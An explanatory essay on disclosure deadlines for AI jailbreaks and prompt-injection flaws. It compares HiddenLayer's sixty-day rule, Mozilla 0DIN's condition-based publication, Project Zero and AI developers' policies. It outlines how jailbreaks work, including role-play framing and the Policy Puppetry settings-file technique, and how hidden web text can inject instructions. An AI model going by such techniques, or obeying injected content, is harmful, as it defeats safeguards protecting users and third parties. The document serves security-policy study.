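# Disclosure deadlines for AI jailbreaks and prompt-injection flaws

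## What a disclosure window is and where sixty days comes from

A disclosure window is the agreed time between privately reporting a security flaw and publishing it. The practice comes from ordinary software, where someone who finds a flaw tells the company that makes the program, waits while the company fixes it, and publishes the details when the time is up. People who test AI systems have adopted this practice, and sometimes the same deadlines, for jailbreaks and prompt injections, two kinds of flaw specific to AI.

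Developers safeguard their AI models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, restricting who may use them, monitoring what people do with them, and adding classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that these safeguards are meant to prevent. One familiar method, which Kumari describes in *Explained: AI jailbreak*, is to present the request as part of a role-play. For example, a cinema's chatbot that has been told never to give away an ending might reveal one when a customer asks it to play a retired critic reminiscing about the film. A universal jailbreak works consistently across many different harmful requests. *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the term similarly. A jailbreak that works on several developers'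 models is called "transferable".

A prompt injection hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, making the system act against its user's wishes. For example, a recipe page might contain white text on a white background that instructs any AI reader to finish with a limerick. A user who asks an assistant to summarise the recipe then gets an unwanted limerick as well. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak, and this difference affects how long a finder should wait before disclosing the flaw.

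### From private report to publication

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines coordinated disclosure as publishing a flaw only after reporting it to the vendor and giving the vendor enough time to deal with it. The fullest public description of the steps comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988.

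A finder sends CERT/CC a written report of the flaw. CERT/CC tries to verify the report, and may decline even a valid one if the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and plans a publication date. The vendor acknowledges the message and then has to check the report, which in practice means reproducing the flaw. Next the vendor develops and tests a patch, and CERT/CC helps warn "downstream" companies whose own products contain the faulty code. One or two weeks before the publication date, the vendor and the finder receive a draft of the public advisory for comment. Everybody publishes on the planned date. If the vendor never answers, it gets a reminder, and then CERT/CC publishes anyway. The finder still owns the information and is free to publish at any time.

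The length of a disclosure window means little unless the reader knows which event starts the count. In CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the 45 days run from the initial report, but in its guidance for finders they run from the first attempt to contact the vendor, which comes after CERT/CC has checked the report. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on 1 March and reports it to a coordinator on 8 March, the coordinator first tries to contact the vendor on 15 March, and the vendor acknowledges the report on 22 March. A sixty-day window would close on 30 April, 7 May, 14 May or 21 May, depending on which of these events starts the count.

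The end of the count is equally unclear, because a short warning to users and a full technical account are different publications. Anthropic, whose models now find many bugs in other people's software, will give vendors 30 days for serious ones from January 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, it will also hold back full technical details until 30 days after a patch becomes available. If a vendor patched a bug on day 25, those details would stay private until day 55. The time to fix is separate from both 30-day periods. It is the number of days from the private report to a fix in the live product, and it depends on who declares the flaw fixed.

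### What the deadline is for

Publishing a flaw on the day it is discovered shows every reader how to attack before any user is protected. Waiting indefinitely also does harm, though less obviously. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Google complained that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while criminals rediscovered the same flaws with the same tools. Users could take no precautions because they didn't know about the flaws. CERT/CC also argues that without a dependable route to publication, people who discover flaws often feel they have no choice but to go public on their own to coerce the vendor.

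A deadline is a compromise, but it also changes the vendor's behaviour, and economists have treated it as a tool for doing so. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public-spirited planner who sets the protected period and a vendor who responds to it. The length of the period affects both how quickly the patch arrives and how good it is, so a planner who cared only about speed could end up with worse patches.

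In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured whether vendors release patches faster once a flaw is public. Using data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the site that ran the Bugtraq security mailing list, they fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a flaw still without a patch will get one at the next moment. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. For example, if flaws had a one per cent chance of being patched on any given day, half would still lack a patch after about 69 days. At nearly two and a half per cent a day, that time would fall to about 28 days. The researchers also found that open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors, that severe flaws were patched sooner, and that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. A second public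 data set gave consistent results.

This is good evidence that publicity speeds repair, with two reservations. Publication was not random, so the flaws that became public may have differed from the rest in ways that would have made the vendor fix them faster anyway. The estimate also compares only disclosure with no disclosure, so it gives no reason to prefer a 45-day window to a 60-day one.

### How sixty days became a figure

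CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is the older one. CERT/CC (2000) announced it on Bugtraq on 3 October 2000, to take effect six days later. The present policy keeps the key sentence almost word for word, and CERT/CC still publishes flaws after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. Active exploitation, an especially serious threat or a flaw in an established standard can change the date. CERT/CC says it does not set a deadline of 30 or 15 days because 45 is already tough for a large organisation and a shorter period "won't realistically help the problem".

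The sixty-day figure came up in a dispute in 2010, after Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, reported a flaw to Microsoft and published it five days later. Critics called this irresponsible. Ormandy replied that he had spent the five days "trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days", according to the iTnews article *Google: Plug critical holes within 60 days*. In a statement on 20 July, Google proposed sixty days as "a reasonable upper bound for a genuinely critical issue in widely deployed software".

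People who repeat the number tend to leave out the qualifications in that sentence. Google meant it for critical flaws only. Its researchers were to set each deadline according to the complexity of the fix, since a design error takes longer to repair than a simple memory bug. They were to set an aggressive deadline if attackers already knew of the flaw. Google offered no data or calculation for choosing sixty days over fifty or seventy.

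Google explained its reasoning that September, after some readers had taken the deadline for a punishment. It conceded that not every bug can be fixed in sixty days. The figure was its judgment of how long a critical flaw may stay open before users are better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for instance by switching off a service or restricting access to it. One commenter under the post had already pointed out that only an administrator with the knowledge and authority to change settings at once can use such a warning, and that most home users are not administrators.

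Google's standard deadline was still 60 days when it cut the period to seven days for critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In February 2015, it raised the standard to 90 days. Project Zero, its bug-hunting team, later allowed up to 30 more days for a patch to reach users, for a maximum of 120. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026 and will cut the deadline back to 60 days on 2 February 2027, then to 30 in 2028.

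The shorter window has to do with the use of AI to find flaws, rather than with flaws in AI itself. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that the 90-day custom rests on four assumptions: that the finder is probably alone, that any other finder will take their time, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts the cases that changed Anand's mind. When he reported a flaw in an online shop, ten other people had already reported it within six weeks. Using a language model, he turned a published patch for the web framework React into a working attack in half an hour. A five-day embargo on a Linux flaw failed within hours because others had independently found and published the same class of bug.

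These are anecdotes, but they all bear on secrecy, which a disclosure window is supposed to protect. A short window puts pressure on the people doing the repairs. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". The same article puts the number of vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 at 100,000, more than double the total for 2025.

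### What changes when the flaw is in a model

All these numbers were developed for software that customers install. Most people use AI models as a hosted service running on the developer's own computers, so a developer who improves a classifier overnight has protected every user by morning. Users don't need an extra month to install the patch. The fix also reveals less to attackers. Anand could build his React attack because he could compare the source code before and after the patch, but when a hosted model changes, outsiders can compare only its behaviour. Both are reasons for a shorter window than installed software gets.

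The arguments for a disclosure deadline hold only if the developer can repair the flaw, which is less certain for an AI model than for ordinary software. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard distinction between a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, and a mitigation, which reduces the harm while the vulnerable code stays. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there may be no faulty line of code to delete. Cattell and colleagues note that the remedy may involve retraining the model, changing its architecture or even redefining its purpose. They add that a model often lacks distinct exploited and non-exploited states. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that such flaws are often harder to identify precisely than software bugs but can still be easy to exploit.

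A jailbreak that appears fixed may still work occasionally. Suppose a jailbreak works on three attempts in ten, and the developer's change reduces that to one in a hundred. If attempts are independent, a tester who repeats the jailbreak twenty times has about a four-in-five chance of seeing no success, and could honestly report it fixed. An attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Monitoring might catch somebody who tries that often, which is one reason developers use several safeguards together. The person who reported the jailbreak cannot easily check the repair, because users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they have, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and after a repair nobody outside the developer can reproduce the original problem.

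How long such repairs take is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong instrument for jailbreaks because solving them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper, a research manager who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides may be talking about different repairs. Blocking a reported technique and its close variants is a mitigation that may take only days or weeks, whereas removing whatever makes models open to jailbreaks is a research problem that no proposed deadline would cover. A disclosure window for jailbreaks therefore makes sense only if the parties agree that a mitigation counts as a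 fix.

Some developers also let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They cannot recall those copies. A better-protected version helps only the people who switch to it, and someone who wants the weaker safeguards will keep the old one. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, makes the related point that disclosure now has to account for modified copies that no one controls. Researchers usually stay silent in exchange for a patch, but the developer cannot patch copies already in circulation, so waiting sixty days does little to protect them. For the same reason, publishing the method exposes those copies permanently.

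Google originally argued that after sixty days users deserve to know enough to defend themselves. This applies well to prompt injection, because someone who learns that a malicious email can hijack their assistant can disconnect it from their mailbox. The likely victims of a jailbreak, however, are third parties who may never have used the model and have no setting to change. Publication can still press the developer to act and inform governments and customers about how far to trust a safeguard, but a general description would be enough for that. The case for releasing a working method on a fixed day is therefore weaker for jailbreaks than for software.

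### Whether any AI rule names sixty days

No industry-wide guideline, contest rule or red-team agreement appears to set a sixty-day disclosure window for AI safeguards. (A red team attacks a system to test it.) Existing reporting channels also differ on whether a finder may publish. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a "limited embargo" that allows reasonable time for a fix, but they do not specify its length.

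Policy proposals have focused on procedures for handling reports. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested principles for safeguard-bypass disclosure programmes and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. They took ordinary vulnerability disclosure as their starting point. In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that two federal bodies receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks, judge their severity and authorise publication. The finder would have to wait for that authorisation, however long it took.

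The deadlines AI companies publish are easily mistaken for rules about AI flaws. Anthropic's 30 and 45 days apply to bugs it reports in other people's software, while a separate policy generally covers what outside researchers report to Anthropic. The clearest published example of a sixty-day deadline from a firm that specialises in AI flaws is HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy*, which applies to the company's own researchers when they report to vendors.

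## Two published rules for AI flaws: HiddenLayer's sixty days and Mozilla's wait for a fix

HiddenLayer sells software that monitors AI systems for attacks, and its researchers look for flaws in other companies' AI products. Its policy is to publish these flaws after sixty days, whether or not the vendor has fixed them. Mozilla runs a bug bounty for AI flaws called 0DIN (the 0Day Investigative Network). For flaws in a model itself, 0DIN sets no date and publishes once it judges that the flaw no longer matters.

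### HiddenLayer's policy, clause by clause

HiddenLayer counts its sixty days from the day it discovers a flaw or receives a written report of one, which may be well before it tells the vendor. If its researchers spend ten days confirming a flaw and writing it up, the vendor has fifty days left when it learns of the flaw. When the sixty days end, HiddenLayer publishes an advisory on its blog, on social media and through the CVE programme, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number.

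HiddenLayer may extend the deadline by 30 days "in special circumstances". Its one example is a vendor that is about to release a patch and has stayed in active contact. The extension gives the vendor time to finish the patch, whereas Project Zero's old 30 extra days gave users time to install it. HiddenLayer does not specify who decides, or whether it would ever grant a second extension.

An older copy of HiddenLayer's policy had the same 60-day clause, but further down HiddenLayer promised vendors a 90-day window. The two lines may have meant the same thing, since 60 days plus the 30-day extension makes 90, but a vendor could reasonably have planned for 90 days from the start. HiddenLayer has since removed the 90-day line. It still wants at least 90 days' written notice from outsiders who find flaws in its own products, though it normally gives other companies 60.

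If a vendor doesn't acknowledge HiddenLayer's first message within 15 days, HiddenLayer treats it as non-responsive and publishes "after 45 days". The same limit applies to obsolete, unmaintained software. The policy doesn't specify when the 45 days start. Counting from discovery would bring publication forward by 15 days, a sensible penalty for ignoring the report. HiddenLayer presumably doesn't intend to count from the end of the 15 days, because that would give a silent vendor sixty days from the first message, more than a cooperative vendor gets.

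HiddenLayer will also publish early if the vendor agrees, for instance when a patch is ready ahead of time. It reserves the right to publish early without the vendor's agreement if it knows that attackers are exploiting a high-severity flaw, or if it believes the flaw could cause severe harm. In those cases it promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to contact the affected company.

The right to publish severe flaws early makes much more sense for software flaws and prompt injections, whose victims can act on a warning, than for jailbreaks. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a nerve agent is among the most severe flaws, so HiddenLayer's policy, read literally, gives the company its strongest claim to publish quickly when publishing the method would do the most damage. The company could avoid this by publishing a warning without the method, since the policy requires only "an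 advisory" and doesn't specify its contents.

The remaining clause covers flaws that the vendor probably cannot fix in time. The vendor must then post its own advisory listing possible mitigations, after which HiddenLayer may share details to help others protect themselves. This clause matters most for AI models, because a developer can often offer only a mitigation. But HiddenLayer cannot make another company post an advisory, and it sets no consequence for refusing, so presumably the sixty days would just run out.

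The policy uses terms from ordinary software security, such as maintainers, patches, obsolete software and CVE numbers, and never mentions jailbreaks. It fits some of HiddenLayer's work very well. HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* lists four recent CVE advisories about Mistral Vibe, a coding tool that runs commands on a user's computer. In each case, the tool fails to check a command properly and runs it without asking the user. Programmers can find and correct these errors in particular pieces of code, but HiddenLayer's best-known discovery is a different kind of flaw.

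### Policy Puppetry

On 24 April 2025, HiddenLayer published a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) described it as universal and transferable. It disguises a request as a kind of settings file, which the model then follows as if it were policy, and adds role-play. The researchers listed 21 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The method worked unchanged on 18 of them and on the other three after small adjustments. The researchers reported only a "yes" for each model and no success rates, so nobody could use their results to measure whether a later mitigation had helped.

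They also printed the working template in full, with examples, so it matters whom they had warned and how long those developers had to respond. McCauley and colleagues don't mention a private report to any of the eight developers, or any reply or fix. Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), published the same day, quotes four people from HiddenLayer and nobody from the developers. HiddenLayer may well have warned some or all of them without mentioning it. Without a date of notice, though, readers can't tell from Policy Puppetry whether the firm kept to its sixty days or whether sixty days was enough.

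The policy would have been hard to apply to GPT-4.1, one of the listed models, which OpenAI released on 14 April 2025, ten days before HiddenLayer published. The policy refers to "a given vulnerability" and doesn't specify whether a flaw shared by several models counts as one vulnerability or several. McCauley told Forbes that the team first found the method effective against GPT-4o and was then surprised that the same prompt worked on practically all the others. If Policy Puppetry is a single flaw, the sixty days started with the discovery on GPT-4o, and any model released later got whatever time was left. If each affected model has its own flaw and its own sixty days, HiddenLayer published too early for GPT-4.1, and a researcher who follows such a rule might never publish, because developers keep releasing new models.

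HiddenLayer had reason to think that waiting would achieve little. In a companion article, it argued that developers had two unappealing options. They could train the model further to suppress the trick, which tends to make the model vulnerable to another trick and can make it worse at legitimate tasks. Or they could try to remove text of this kind from the training data, which has proved infeasible for other unwanted content. HiddenLayer then recommended its own product, which checks a model's inputs and behavior without changing the model.

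I don't need to reject that argument to notice a gap in it.

Developers can run checks of this kind themselves, and many already do, using classifiers. Adding one is a mitigation that needs no retraining, so a few weeks' warning could have helped the eight developers even if the underlying weakness is as deep as HiddenLayer believes.

HiddenLayer has since suggested that the flaw, or one like it, is still open. In its summary of a podcast with its chief executive, Chris Sestito, HiddenLayer refers to a jailbreak it published "two years ago" that "still works on every major model". It doesn't name the jailbreak, and Policy Puppetry is closer to a year and a half old. If the claim is right, publishing the flaw in full did not get it completely fixed, which is some evidence against the theory that publicity speeds fixes. But the summary contains no test results, and a jailbreak that "still works"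 might succeed nine times in ten or once in a thousand. HiddenLayer also sells protection against jailbreaks, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Mozilla's terms: a date for applications, a condition for models

0DIN buys reports from independent researchers. Under its terms of 2 October 2026, 0DIN invites a researcher to send a short summary first, then says within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and what it might be worth. The researcher then decides whether to submit the details, which 0DIN tries to validate within two weeks. If they sign a contract, 0DIN pays within 30 days and tries to contact the vendor. The vendor first gets only an overview and must opt in to receive the full report.

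0DIN's next step depends on where the flaw is. It defines an application flaw as one that starts with a prompt injection and ends in an unauthorised action, such as an email assistant sending private files to a stranger. For these flaws, once 0DIN has reached the vendor, it allows up to 120 days for a fix before it publishes. If three attempts over two weeks fail to reach anyone, it publishes within another 30 days.

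0DIN sets no such limit for flaws in the model, which include jailbreaks. It publishes once it determines, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw has been mitigated enough to have no material effect on mainstream models. It does not define a material effect or list the mainstream models. It also has no rule for a developer that never answers, because the two-week procedure covers only applications.

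Treating jailbreaks and prompt injections differently makes sense, since a dated warning helps the victims of a prompt injection far more than those of a jailbreak. 0DIN's approach burdens researchers, because those who have signed a contract must keep the details confidential until 0DIN publishes them, which may never happen for a jailbreak. In return, 0DIN pays between $500 and $1,000 for a jailbreak, according to its *Program Scope*.

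0DIN has also changed which jailbreaks it will buy, in a way that probably lengthens the wait. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, announced that a jailbreak must now work in at least two categories of forbidden content, such as drug synthesis and copyright violation. Eddings's explanation is that a jailbreak limited to one category usually exploits a narrow gap in training, which the vendor patches and is done with, while one that works across categories points to a structural weakness that is harder to patch. 0DIN scores jailbreaks with a formula that favours breadth:

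Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × adaptability across categories + 0.3 × quality of the output)

A jailbreak with full marks for adaptability and quality scores 6.3 if it affects one vendor in ten and one model in twenty, and 10 if it affects every vendor and model. This is a sensible way to find the most serious problems, but it also means that 0DIN prefers to buy the jailbreaks that will take longest to meet its condition for publication.

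### The backlog and the paid feed

On 24 November 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 public reports and 796 hidden ones, so about nine in ten were hidden. The hidden total had grown by 29 from 767 on 24 August, while the public total was the same on both dates.

Unless 0DIN removed or swapped any between August and November, 767 of the reports had been hidden for at least 92 days, longer than HiddenLayer's window even with the extension.

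They give very little information about how long fixes take, because the public entries show neither the date of the report nor the date of any repair. The page would show the same 796 hidden flaws whether developers had mitigated all of them within a week and 0DIN had been slow to publish them, or developers had mitigated none. The hidden total may also include application flaws whose 120 days are still running and reports that are only a day old.

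Even a public entry is weak evidence that a flaw was fixed. One entry describes a jailbreak of Grok 2 and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, while 0DIN now lists Grok 4 and Grok 4.2 as the models in scope. A flaw in Grok 2 could meet 0DIN's condition of no longer affecting mainstream models because people had moved to Grok 4, even if nobody had fixed it.

0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to paying customers, who get the same reports that vendors use to fix the flaws. The researcher who found a flaw may not discuss it during that time. A bank that has built a chatbot on another company's model could use the reports to test it against unpublished jailbreaks and add its own filters, months before the public hears of them. But each additional reader could leak the reports, and the bounty terms contain nothing about who these customers are or how 0DIN vets them.

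The paid feed also gives 0DIN a financial reason to wait, because a report loses its value as early access once it is public. HiddenLayer has the opposite incentive, since an alarming publication advertises its product. There is no evidence that either organisation has mistimed a release for money. Still, each decides alone when to publish, and outsiders cannot check 0DIN's judgment that a flaw no longer matters.

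### One report under both rules

Suppose that on day 0 a researcher discovers a universal jailbreak of one developer's hosted model, and that it works nine times in ten. The developer hears about it on day 5. On day 20 it updates a classifier, which blocks most attempts, but on day 60 the jailbreak still works one time in ten. In one case, the researcher works for HiddenLayer. In the other, the researcher is independent and sells the report to 0DIN, which validates it and signs a contract within five days. This assumes 0DIN works quickly; if it took all the time it allows itself, the developer might hear nothing until about day 20.

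| Day | HiddenLayer | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sixty days begin. | No countdown begins. |
| 5 | HiddenLayer tells the developer, which has 55 days left. | 0DIN sends the developer an overview and offers the full report. |
| 20 | The developer's time to acknowledge the report runs out. If both sides accept the mitigation as sufficient, they can agree to publish early. | 0DIN can publish if it judges that the mitigation is sufficient. |
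| 35 | The countdown continues. | 0DIN's time to pay the researcher runs out. |
| 45 or 50 | If the developer never acknowledged the report, HiddenLayer publishes, depending on which event started the 45 days. | The researcher stays silent. |
| 60 | HiddenLayer publishes an advisory, unless it has granted 30 more days. | The researcher stays silent, unless 0DIN considers one success in ten immaterial. |
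| 90 | HiddenLayer publishes if it granted the extension. | The researcher stays silent. |
| 125 | The advisory has been public for at least 35 days. | The limit for an application flaw would expire, but a jailbreak has no limit. |

On day 60, HiddenLayer has to decide whether to extend the deadline and how much to publish. The developer qualifies for an extension if it has kept in touch and is about to release a better classifier. If it has no further improvement coming, HiddenLayer's example gives it no grounds for more time. Publishing a full account would then make a usable jailbreak public. If the jailbreak works one time in ten and attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An advisory that left out the method would also comply with the policy.

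0DIN has to decide whether one success in ten is material. It may not be for a jailbreak that reproduces song lyrics, but it surely is for one that produces weapons instructions, because the attacker may need only one good answer. 0DIN has published no threshold, so the developer cannot know how well its fix must work, and the researcher cannot predict when they will be free to publish.

### A date or a condition

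The best argument for a fixed date is that nobody has to decide whether the flaw is gone. When a jailbreak fails nine times in ten, the developer and the researcher can reasonably disagree about whether it is fixed. A fixed date also gives the developer a reason to hurry, an effect for which Arora and colleagues found good evidence in ordinary software, and it guarantees that the researcher can eventually speak publicly. It fails in the invented case above, where the jailbreak still works on day 60 and publishing the method would mostly help attackers.

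A condition avoids that harm by keeping the method private for as long as it is dangerous. It also allows for some mitigations taking days and others needing a new model, and developers have no deadline that might lead them to rush out a poor repair. But the condition may never be met, especially for the structural flaws that 0DIN most wants to buy. A developer that does nothing faces no publicity, and its customers go on trusting a safeguard that a handful of people know is broken. The method may not stay secret anyway. 0DIN evidently expects researchers to find the same flaw independently, since it has detailed rules for dividing a bounty among them, and attackers can find it too without reporting it.

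0DIN could remove some of the discretion by setting a numerical threshold. For example, it could promise to publish once a jailbreak worked less than 1 per cent of the time. A tester who made 299 independent attempts and saw no success could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below that threshold. This is feasible with automated testing, but the tester would have to repeat the test for each kind of harmful request and after each important change to the model. The tester would also need the developer's permission to avoid losing the account. A threshold would make the condition checkable, but it would not make a slow developer fix the flaw sooner.

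A rule could instead set a date for announcing that a flaw exists and a condition for publishing the technique. In the invented case, HiddenLayer or 0DIN would announce on day 60 that a universal jailbreak of the named model still worked one time in ten, and would withhold the technique until the rate fell below a stated level. The developer's customers could then decide how much to rely on the safeguard, and the developer would have a public failure to correct. Attackers would learn that a jailbreak exists, which might encourage some to look for it, but they would still have to find it. HiddenLayer could do this under its present policy, but 0DIN would have to change its terms. 0DIN's customers would still be paying for the details that stayed private.

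## When a deadline is extended, and who decides

Most finders who publish a deadline decide for themselves whether to extend it. A vendor can ask for more time and give its reasons, but the finder can refuse. The vendor's consent usually matters only when somebody wants to publish early.

### Project Zero's fourteen days

The best-known extension rule belonged to Google's Project Zero, which abolished it in November 2026. It was part of the old 90+30 policy, which gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it. In Project Zero's own examples, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero published that day.

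A vendor that had nearly finished a patch could ask Project Zero for a grace period, but had to commit to releasing the patch by day 104. Project Zero would then publish on day 120, the same day as if the vendor had patched on day 90, so a patch on day 104 left users 16 days to install it instead of 30. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days and the grace period three.

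In February 2015, Google introduced the 14-day extension and a rule that moved deadlines off weekends and American public holidays (Google, 2015). One vendor had been due to release its monthly patches two days after the disclosure deadline. Publishing the flaw on the deadline in such a case exposes users for two days for almost no benefit.

In an FAQ last updated on 29 July 2025, Project Zero (2019) listed 1,927 issues since the grace period began. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 (12 per cent) within the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Its headline figure of 96.9 per cent "fixed under deadline" includes the fixes made during the grace period.

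Of the 298 issues that missed day 90, four in five needed no more than 14 more days. That supports short extensions, though vendors knew about the grace period and some may have planned for day 104 from the start. Vendors' record of meeting the 90-day deadline seems to have changed little in a decade. In February 2015, Google reported that vendors had met it for 85 per cent of the 154 bugs fixed by then. It also reported 95 per cent for bugs both filed and fixed since 1 October 2014, but that figure overstates vendors' performance, because a bug filed after mid-November could not yet have taken more than 90 days.

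Longer extensions were very rare. Project Zero listed ten in 2,103 cases, from only five discoveries. It is known for strict deadlines but extended them when a repair was hard enough. Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, got 216 days, and a group of flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems got between 136 and 174. Four of the ten were flaws that attackers were already exploiting, for which Google extended a seven-day deadline to between 23 and 101 days.

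Project Zero now publishes on day 90 whatever the vendor has done. Users have 43 days before the details are published if the patch comes out on day 47, but only one if it comes out on day 89. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that attackers can now turn a patch into an attack so quickly that withholding the details for another month only creates a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero dropped the grace period because it now finds several flaws a week in a given product, up from a few a year, and deciding with each vendor whether a bug is fixed or deserves more time was "quickly becoming unmanageable". According to Help Net Security, hardware flaws may still get extra time.

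If vendors had worked at the same speed without a grace period, Project Zero would have published 298 unpatched flaws since 2015 instead of 60. Some vendors would surely have worked faster, but others might not have. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change could lead some of them to stop trying.

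Project Zero defends publishing unpatched flaws on the grounds that it rarely helps attackers much. A typical report describes one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument does not apply well to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak is often a complete attack in a paragraph of text that a reader can copy and paste. Project Zero concedes that attackers who wait for published flaws prefer those that need little further work, and jailbreaks belong in that group.

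### Fourteen days, thirty days or "rare circumstances"

The security firm Trail of Bits modelled its policy on Project Zero's and still uses 90+30. It also offers 14 extra days on request, but then publishes on day 104. As a result, users of a product patched on day 90 have until day 120 to install the fix, while users of one patched on day 91 have until day 104, 16 days earlier. For a very severe flaw or a complex fix, Trail of Bits reserves the right to delay publication further, with no stated maximum.

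The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, gives vendors more time at first but is stricter about extensions. Its *Disclosure Policy* sets a 120-day deadline and allows extensions "only in rare circumstances", at the initiative's sole discretion. If the vendor has no reasonable explanation when the deadline passes, the initiative publishes a limited advisory that includes mitigation advice.

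The policy gives vendors a new, shorter deadline when a patch turns out to be incomplete, and AI developers might find this its most useful part. The new deadline is 30 days for a critical bug that attackers are exploiting or are about to exploit, 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws where the first patch gives some protection and exploitation is not imminent, and 90 days for everything else. A new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak but misses a close variant is much like an incomplete patch. Because the second deadline is set in advance, the researcher and the developer don't have to argue about whether the first repair counted. But a developer that used both periods in full could take 180 days, which is a long time for a jailbreak to stay open.

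Mindgard, a company that tests AI products for security flaws, is the only one of these finders with terms written for AI. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows extensions of up to 30 days for a vendor that can show progress, such as a patch ready for testing, and Mindgard may renew them if the progress continues. Mindgard accepts that some AI flaws need retraining, which takes time, and will consider this when a vendor asks for an extension. In return, the vendor must protect users in the meantime, for example by filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

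Mindgard also accepts filters and rewritten instructions as repairs in their own right, but it judges how robust they are and may keep the case open if someone can defeat the repair by rewording the prompt. It has not published a success rate or number of attempts for judging robustness, so a developer can't test its fix against Mindgard's standard before asking for more time.

The length of Mindgard's basic window is unclear. The policy's introduction sets a 90-day deadline, but the timeline has Mindgard publishing 30 days after its first report, and a later clause on emergencies also refers to day 30. The 90 days could be 30 days plus two renewals, but Mindgard doesn't explain it that way. A developer that receives a report should ask for the publication date in writing.

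### When AI developers are the finders

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI to find flaws in other people's software, but they take opposite approaches to disclosure deadlines. Each company's rules show how it thinks a vendor should behave.

For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Until then, the deadline is 90 days. A vendor that is making progress as the deadline approaches may get 14 more days on request. If a flaw is being actively exploited, the target is seven days, with seven more on request for a maintainer who is working on a fix. Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust any deadline in "extenuating circumstances", including exceptionally complex repairs, and promises to explain the change.

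Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer about severity, so a maintainer who rates a serious bug as moderate gains 15 days without asking for an extension. With the 14-day extension, the longest ordinary wait is 59 days for a moderate flaw and 44 for a serious one. Project Zero avoids this by ignoring severity, reasoning that it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a bug.

Anthropic's workload has already made its deadlines hard to keep. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the others had been reported too recently to be overdue. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, had earlier questioned whether Anthropic would enforce its own policy when 168 more findings were due to reach the 90-day limit within a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic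 has now given maintainers 30 more days on every serious bug that had passed the limit. Maintainers did not have to ask for the extension or show progress.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no deadline to extend, because the company does "not commit to strict publication timelines". It usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent, but keeps the right to publish without it in several situations, including active exploitation, a vendor that can't be reached, and a vendor that has not "acted with appropriate diligence". OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left timelines open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. A year later, Anthropic and Project Zero responded to the same increase in bugs by shortening their deadlines.

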